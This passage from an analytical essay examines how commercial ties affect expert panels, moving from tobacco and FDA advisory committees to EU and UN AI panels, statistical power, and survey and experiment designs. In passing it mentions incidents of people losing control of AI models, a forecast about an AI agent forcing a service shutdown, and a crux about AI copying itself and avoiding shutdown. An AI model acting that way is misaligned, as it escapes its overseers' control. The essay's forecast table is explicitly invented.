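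The best protection in the American case was a rule that made submissions public. John Slade, a physician who had spoken to the committee as an independent expert, obtained the companies' answers to the 12 questions and sent the committee a point-by-point rebuttal.

Novotny (2013) draws a harsher lesson from the same documents in *Irreconcilable Conflict*, arguing that governments should never treat the tobacco industry as a stakeholder. He would let companies comment like anyone else, but not as partners in solving a problem that their profits depend on. His argument rests on the tobacco companies' record, including a US court ruling that they had deceived the public for decades, so it applies to AI companies only as far as their conduct comes to resemble that record.

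### When the conflicts run against the industry

The 2009 US law that gave the FDA power over tobacco created an advisory committee with nine voting members and three non-voting seats for manufacturers and growers. Anyone who had taken money from a tobacco business in the previous 18 months could not vote. In 2011 the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

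Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, and R.J. Reynolds sued, alleging that three voting members of the FDA committee had conflicts of interest because they were paid as expert witnesses against tobacco companies and as consultants to makers of stop-smoking drugs. In July 2014 a federal judge agreed, ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred the agency from relying on the menthol report. An appeals court reversed the decision in January 2016 without deciding whether the three members had conflicts. It held that the companies lacked standing to sue because any harm to them was too remote and uncertain.

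The law had screened only for money from the tobacco industry. An expert witness for the plaintiffs has a clear interest in a finding that cigarettes do harm, though people who testify against tobacco companies usually reached that view long before a lawyer contacted them. Congress could reasonably have treated such ties differently from ties to tobacco companies, but it had not said so for witness fees or drug company consultancies, and the dispute left the report in doubt for nearly five years.

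The FDA has also excluded people with tobacco industry ties from its formal elicitations. For estimates published in 2018, it asked eight outside experts what smokers would do if cigarettes contained almost no nicotine. A model that used their answers projected that adult smoking could fall from about 15% to as low as 1.4%. The exclusion kept out people with firsthand knowledge of how customers reacted to such a cigarette, since Philip Morris had once sold one, called Next. But *Clearing the Smoke* had already described Next's failure in the market, so the experts could use that lesson without company staff on the panel.

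### Votes on new drugs

The best measurements come from the FDA's drug committees, because they hold formal votes and their public transcripts record each member's declared interests. Lurie and colleagues found that at least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004, and that more than half of the committee's regular members did at 22%.

The researchers could analyse votes at 76 meetings about specific products. If the FDA had removed everyone with a conflict, the margin would have become less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and unchanged at four. The result would not have flipped at any meeting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters praised the study as proof that the agency's policies worked, although leading critics of the agency had conducted it.

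The count of 31 to eight is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many of the votes were unanimous. If a committee votes 13 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them shrinks the margin from 13 to 10, even though they voted the same way as everyone else.

Comparing members within the same meeting is a better test. At meetings that split, members with any conflict of interest were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one. If 60% of members without conflicts voted yes, about 66% of members with conflicts would. A typical product meeting had about 13 voters, three of them with conflicts, so the conflicts would add only about a fifth of a vote in total, which would rarely change the result.

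Most of the conflicts were with competitors of the company seeking approval. Members with these ties were the most likely to support the drug (1.20 times as likely as members with no conflict), even though their financial interest was in opposing it. People who work with drug companies may think better of drugs regardless of who makes them, in which case the pattern would reflect selection more than financial self-interest.

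Conflicts can still decide a close vote. In February 2005, two months after the study period ended, a committee considered three COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that raised the risk of heart attacks. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

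*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting for approval, compared with members who had no ties. Members of that company's advisory boards had 4.97 times the odds. If 60% of members without ties voted yes, about 69% of the first group and 88% of the second would have done so. Members with interests in both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none.

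The last result is the most useful for AI because it suggests that a professor with grants from four rival AI companies may be a safer panellist than one who advises a single company, even if the first receives more money. Companies also choose their own advisory boards, so the 88% probably includes people who already admired the company's work. An organiser deciding whether to ban paid advisers needs to know whether the payment changed their views or the company picked people who already agreed with it, because in the second case ending the payment won't change the vote. An organiser who only wants to predict how a panellist will vote doesn't need to know this.

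In 2007 Congress made it much harder for people with conflicts of interest to sit on FDA advisory committees. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval rose, which lawmakers had not intended. Less expert members may have found it harder to challenge a company's presentation, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better applications. They also found that the direction of the bias depended on how a conflict was defined. Conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure, but less likely under a broader one. Congress relaxed the rules in 2012.

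### Speaking without voting

Some bodies let company staff take part but keep them out of the decision. FDA drug committees have long included an industry member who cannot vote. In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that employees of companies it regulates would no longer be official members where the law allowed their exclusion, though they could still attend meetings. According to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*, they would have to sit in the audience unless the panel could not find their expertise elsewhere.

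BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* quotes Genevieve Kanter in its title. She had published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter. The article also reported that a 1997 law requires industry involvement. Kanter's doubt that a ban would change much is understandable, since industry members did not vote and, according to MedTech Dive, did not usually drive the discussion.

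The FDA planned to give patients and caregivers a larger role at the same time, which may reintroduce company money indirectly. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the agency has given less attention to representatives whose organisations receive drug company support. Lurie and colleagues had also found company funding among members of the public who spoke at meetings. Of 44 speeches by patient groups that declared an organisational interest, 32 acknowledged money from a company with a stake in the hearing.

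The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that classifies causes of cancer, separates roles more finely. Working group members assess the evidence and vote. Experts with essential knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists", but they may not write about the cancer data or join the evaluation. The same limits apply to scientists whom companies and campaign groups send as observers. In 2015, when a working group classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, its manufacturer Monsanto had an observer at the meeting. Christopher Portier, an invited specialist, was working part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. He later became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto.

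IARC's rule treated both interests the same way, unlike the American tobacco law. The industry still attacked the agency for years, partly because a rule about who votes cannot control who influences the voters beforehand. But because Portier had not voted, the critics had to argue about what he said in the meeting.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, allows company scientists to help write its reports. Authors declare their interests and normally have to resolve any conflict or leave, but working for an energy company does not in itself disqualify them. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil was a lead author of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. To limit bias, the IPCC relies on having many authors for each chapter and on open review. Any expert can comment on the drafts, and the panel publishes the comments with the authors'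 replies. Governments, several of which own oil companies, then approve the summary line by line.

The US National Academies fall between the two. They bar members with a financial conflict unless it is unavoidable and publicly disclosed, and their committees hear from companies in open session before deliberating in private. Non-voting roles work best when a group decides by vote. They would have made little difference in the workshop that scored e-cigarettes, whose members agreed on each score through discussion. The British MPs and staff who heard from tobacco companies on e-cigarettes gave extra weight to spoken evidence, even though the witnesses had no vote.

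### The EU and UN panels on AI

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 people to a scientific panel that helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. The panel can warn the Commission's AI Office that a model poses a risk across Europe. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their two-year term, from being employed by any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) applied the same test to applicants. The regulation also requires members to declare any interest that others might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close family, and the Commission must publish the declarations.

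The October 2024 draft required members to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final rule does not mention shares, which members only have to declare, and it does not cover former jobs. Members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models, sometimes with the companies that make them. Under the regulation, what matters in a case like his is whether any contract could affect his independence, and readers have to consult the published declarations to judge that.

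Like the American tobacco law, the rule covers only ties to providers. According to the European Commission, most panel members work in academia and the others in the public sector, independent research or civil society. An AI company could object that a campaigner for stricter rules may join while its own engineers may not. On the same day, the Commission appointed an Advisory Forum that includes industry, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). MLex reported 174 members from companies, universities and civil society in *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

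The United Nations chose a looser rule. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. UN staff cannot join, but the resolution does not exclude company employees. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, so up to two could work for the same company. The panel summarises research and has no part in enforcement, so having a company scientist as a member is less worrying than it would be in the EU.

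### What exclusion costs in AI

A strict ban on company ties would leave few AI experts to choose from. Casper and colleagues reproduce an analysis by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that the large majority of the computer science professors it covered at a few leading universities had worked for a big technology company or received its money. Those universities attract more of this funding than most, so the share elsewhere is probably lower, but they also supply many of the people whom governments consult. Excluding everyone with a past tie would select for people who are early in their careers, work in other fields or object to company money on principle. The last group would bring its own opinions, as the doctors who agreed to work with a tobacco sponsor did.

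Under its older approach, the FDA weighed each conflict of interest individually. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, it could let a person with a conflict take part if the interest was too small to affect their integrity, or if the agency's need for them outweighed the conflict. This keeps indispensable people, but the agency that wants their help also decides whether they are indispensable. Outsiders could check these decisions if the agency published each one with its reason and the names of the other people it approached.

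The EU's rules give the panel, which has no company employees, other ways to get information from companies. If three members ask, the panel can hold a hearing with companies and other interested parties, and the Commission must publish the participants and conclusions. The Commission did not have to publish these for the private workshops on the code of practice. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. A request needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse it.

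The power to demand documents matters most for subjects on which the companies hold nearly all the evidence. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. A company engineer at that meeting could have volunteered facts that nobody thought to request, whereas a demand for documents produces only what the members knew to ask for.

To protect trade secrets, the regulation also allows only the member leading the task and the contributors working on it to read the answers, and the Commission may appoint one leader and two contributors. A formal warning about a model needs a majority of the whole panel, which means at least 31 votes. Up to 28 of those 31 votes could come from members who have not seen the company's data and are relying on the three who have.

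## Panel designs that can measure the effect of commercial stakes

Excluding company staff from a panel removes their knowledge along with their influence. If the panel includes enough of them, the organiser can instead measure how much they change the result. Most AI panels have too few, so a finding of "no significant difference" between company staff and other experts often means only that the groups were small.

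### How large a gap a panel can detect

Suppose an organiser asks two groups a yes-or-no question and tests whether their answers differ. The smallest gap that the test will probably detect is

gap ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups and *p* is the share of people who say yes. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. When about half of the people say yes, the formula simplifies to 1.4 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

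| Groups compared | Sizes | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff and computer scientists in LEAP | 76 and 76 | 23 points |
| Company staff and economists in the 2025–26 growth survey | 27 and 69 | 32 points |
| Frontier company staff and everyone else in the Delphi study of AI risks | 9 and 218 | 48 points |

The last row uses the numbers from Saeri and colleagues. If half of the other 218 experts said yes to a question, the nine company staff would have to be almost unanimous for the test to reliably detect a difference. Recruiting more professors would hardly help, because the size of the smaller group limits what the test can detect. Even with a million professors, the smallest detectable gap would be 47 percentage points.

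LEAP's groups are much larger, but if company staff and computer scientists really differed by ten points on a yes-or-no question, the test would still miss the difference about three times in four. Detecting a ten-point gap reliably would take about 390 people in each group, more than LEAP's whole panel of experts.

Organisers can detect smaller gaps with the same number of participants by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The standard deviation of the answers then replaces √(*p*(1 − *p*)) in the formula. If it is 20 points, a comparison of two groups of 76 can detect a gap of about nine points. Averaging each person's answers to ten related questions reduces the detectable gap to between five and six points if the answers to any two questions have a correlation of 0.3. The questions must be worded so that a higher answer always means the same thing, such as faster progress.

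Organisers should also publish a confidence interval for the gap between groups, not just whether the gap is statistically significant. If two groups of 76 differ by three percentage points on a yes-or-no question, the 95% interval runs from −13 to 19 points. Seeing that range would keep readers from mistaking the result for evidence that employers make no difference.

### A panel of 120 people

Suppose a government wants advice on AI and can afford 120 experts. The organiser first has each candidate fill in a confidential form covering current and recent employers, consultancy work, research grants, and free access to models or computing power. Candidates also report the value of any shares in AI companies, in broad bands, and any income from organisations that gain when people worry about AI, such as safety testers, law firms and campaign groups.

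A checkbox for "industry" or a list of affiliations would miss most of the panelists' commercial stakes. More than 30 of the 188 people who wrote the Delphi study with Saeri describe themselves as "Independent", which could mean a retired professor, a consultant to AI companies or an engineer who doesn't want to name her employer.

The organiser then reserves 30 places for each of four groups: staff of frontier AI companies, people with other financial ties to AI companies (such as professors with company grants), people whose work benefits from stricter rules or greater alarm, and people with no recorded stake. Some candidates will have two stakes, like a safety tester who still owns shares in a former employer, so the organiser needs a written rule for placing them. Half of each group should be machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, differences in discipline could explain a gap between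 groups, as they seem to explain some of the gaps in growth forecasts.

Equal quotas make the groups easier to compare, but they also make the panel's overall average depend partly on the organiser's choice of group sizes. Frontier company staff make up a quarter of this panel because the organiser gave them 30 places. The report should therefore present each group's answers first and state the weights used in any combined figure.

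Before anyone answers, the organiser publishes the questions, the groups and the few comparisons that the analysis will rely on. An analyst who tests 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if no real gaps exist, and a company or campaign group could then publicise whichever one suited it.

The questionnaire has 20 questions that will resolve within about a year and a handful about the more distant future. Experts first answer alone, and the organiser uses these answers to compare groups, because differences between groups can shrink once experts see each other's answers. The table gives invented results for three of the questions. In each cell, the first figure is the group's average answer, and the figure in brackets is the average for the rest of the panel.

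| Group of 30 | An AI model passes a named test by the end of 2027 | An AI agent forces a hospital, bank or power company to suspend a service in 2027 | AI can do most desk jobs by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company staff | 70% (65%) | 12% (29%) | 62% (49%) |
| Other ties to AI companies | 66% (66%) | 20% (27%) | 50% (53%) |
| Gain from stricter rules or alarm | 68% (65%) | 44% (19%) | 58% (50%) |
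| No recorded stake | 60% (68%) | 24% (25%) | 38% (57%) |
| Whole panel | 66% | 25% | 52% |

If the standard deviation within each group is 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between any two groups is about ten points either way. The ten-point gap on the test question between frontier staff and people without a stake could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

The question about suspended services shows why the bracketed figures are useful. The whole panel's 25% is almost the same as the 24% from people with no stake because the answers from frontier staff (12%) and from people who gain from alarm (44%) roughly cancelled out. An official who planned to act if the chance exceeded 20% would act on the panel's average, but not if the answers from people who gain from alarm were left out. Knowing that her decision depended on one group, she could ask its members for their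 evidence.

When asked about desk jobs, staff at frontier AI companies and people who gain from alarm about AI both gave higher estimates than people with no stake. Both groups benefit if the public thinks AI is powerful, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

At the end of 2027 the organiser scores the short-term questions. If an AI agent has forced a service to close, the frontier staff's average forecast will have a Brier score of 0.77 and the 44% forecast a score of 0.31, where lower is better. If none has, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.19. The outcome of a single question could be due to luck, so the questionnaire needs many such questions.

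### Experiments that separate bias from information

A randomized experiment can help explain a gap between groups, because two random halves of the same group should know roughly the same things.

An organiser could split company staff and people without a stake into two halves each, telling one half that officials will use their answers to write regulations and the other that the answers are for research only. Both statements can be true if the organiser sends the government only the first half's answers. If company staff who expect to influence regulation rate the dangers lower than their colleagues in the other half do, and people without a stake answer similarly in both halves, the difference is unlikely to come from what company staff know. Economists have run experiments like this in surveys that ask the public how much they would pay to protect the environment. None of the AI surveys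 discussed so far has done so.

An earlier suggestion was to pay a random half of the company staff for accuracy. Political scientists have done this with American voters, and small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Many voters had apparently been giving answers that favoured their party rather than the answers they believed. LEAP pays all its panellists for accuracy, so it has no unpaid group to compare them with. An experiment with AI company staff would need questions that resolve soon.

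These experiments need many more people than the 120-person panel has. Splitting each of its groups in half would leave 15 people in each arm. To detect that an instruction moved company staff by ten points more than people with no stake, an organiser would need about 125 people in each of the four arms, or 500 in total. Varying the payment by question needs fewer people. Each expert answers some randomly chosen questions for money and others for nothing, and the organiser compares that expert's paid and unpaid answers, so differences between individuals matter much less.

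A third approach is to follow people who leave AI companies. As a check on their nuclear results, Anadón and colleagues fitted an equation with a separate constant for each expert, which absorbs everything about a person that doesn't change. Each of their experts had only one employer, so the equation could not estimate the employer's effect. Questioning the same panel every month can provide that estimate, because some of its members will change jobs.

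LEAP could compare the forecasts of industry members who leave their companies with those of members who stay, but this would take years. If a tenth of its 76 industry members left each year, about 23 would have left after three years. If the change in a person's forecast had a standard deviation of 15 points, the organisers could then detect a difference of about ten points between the two groups' average changes.

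People don't leave companies at random either. Some resign because their views have changed, as Coxon did at Anthropic over safety, so a change in their forecasts may have caused them to leave. Layoffs would give a cleaner comparison. Many leavers also keep their shares, so they still have much of their stake. This is another reason to record shareholdings separately from employment. If forecasts change only when people sell their shares, the shares are a more likely cause than the job.

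### Advisers with opposed interests

Another approach is to recruit people whose stakes conflict. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, modeled a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They found that consulting both is always better than consulting one if the experts lean in opposite directions, but that the second never helps if both lean the same way.

The earlier example of the official and his adviser can be extended to show why. The official had to choose a number between 0 and 1, and an adviser who wanted it to be 0.1 too high still cut the official's average squared error by 63%.

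Now suppose the official has a second adviser, who also knows the right number but wants the choice to be 0.1 below it. The upward-leaning adviser says whether the number is above 0.2, and the downward-leaning one says whether it is above 0.8. The official chooses the middle of the range that their answers leave, which is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. If the right number is exactly 0.2, the upward-leaning adviser wants 0.3, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, so he gains nothing by lying. The same is true of the other adviser at 0.8. The official's error is now 77% lower than without advice.

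The official learns most when an adviser speaks against his own interest. If the adviser who wants a high number says the right one is below 0.2, or the adviser who wants a low number says it is above 0.8, the official can believe him. If neither says this, the official knows only that the number is between 0.2 and 0.8.

Krishna and Morgan found that an official cannot learn the exact number from experts who each speak only once, but may be able to if they debate at length and can rebut each other. A hearing in which company scientists and their critics answer each other's claims is closer to such a debate than a panel whose members each submit one figure.

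The theory assumes that both experts know the truth, that the official knows which way each one leans, and that the experts don't collude. In AI policy, the first assumption often fails, because a company's critics haven't seen its unreleased models and nobody knows what AI will do in 2040. The second can fail too, since an employee may gain from playing a danger down or playing it up. On some questions, such as the one about desk jobs, the experts' interests aren't opposed, so hearing from both sides would add little.

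The closest real exercise in AI chose participants for their opposing views rather than their commercial stakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

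The two groups hardly converged. The median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31.

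The cruxes were more useful than the debate. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the other side would worry less if it didn't. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. The two sides agreed much more closely about the next thousand years, with median probabilities of 40% and 30% that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity.

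Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not. The 2023 project and experience elsewhere give little support for that. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers surveyed said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group thought both theories had improved.

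The 2023 project also can't show the effect of commercial stakes. The worried participants came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, so the funder helped choose one side. A commenter on the institute's post argued that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do, because safety work matters most if the danger is real. That is speculation about motives, but a stake form would have given readers something to check it against.

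An organiser could repeat the exercise with ten frontier company staff and ten people who gain from stricter rules, and ask them to name the questions whose answers would change their minds instead of asking them to agree. The 120-person panel could then include those questions in its short-term forecasts. Each side would find it harder to dismiss the result because it had helped choose the evidence.

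### What the design costs

Paying the 120 experts $100 an hour for six hours each would cost $72,000, before accuracy prizes and the organiser's own staff. The adversarial collaboration took its 22 participants roughly 1,200 hours in total, which would cost about $120,000 at the same rate.

Recruiting participants may be harder than paying them. At the 1.4% response rate of company staff in the growth survey, filling the 30 frontier places would take more than 2,000 invitations, and some companies may not let their staff take part. Saeri and colleagues invited people from their own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they approached in these two ways, 163 completed the survey, or about 20%. But colleagues often share opinions, and the researchers could still identify only nine participants as frontier company staff.

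The most serious drawback is the risk of exposing participants. Suppose the organiser published each answer from the 30 frontier staff with the person's company (one of five), job type (one of three) and share band (one of four). There are 60 possible combinations, so if all were equally common, about 18 of the 30 people would have a combination nobody else shared. A manager who knew an employee's job and rough shareholding could look up that employee's opinion of the company's safety. The Delphi study also lists many of its panellists as co-authors, with their employers, which would make such matching easier.

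Averages can also reveal an individual's answer. If an organiser publishes an average of 62% for 30 staff, then a corrected average of 61% after one person withdraws, anyone can work out that the missing answer was 30 × 62 − 29 × 61, or 91%. Reports that give results with and without each group are safe only if the groups are large and no two published figures come from sets of respondents that differ by only one or two people.

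An organiser can reduce these risks by publishing results only for groups of at least ten and by having an independent body, such as a national statistics office, hold the stake forms. Outside researchers could send their analysis to that body and receive only the totals. Some of the people with the most shares will still refuse to fill in the form. The organiser should count these refusals by type of employer, because a panel that loses these people would understate the effect of commercial stakes.
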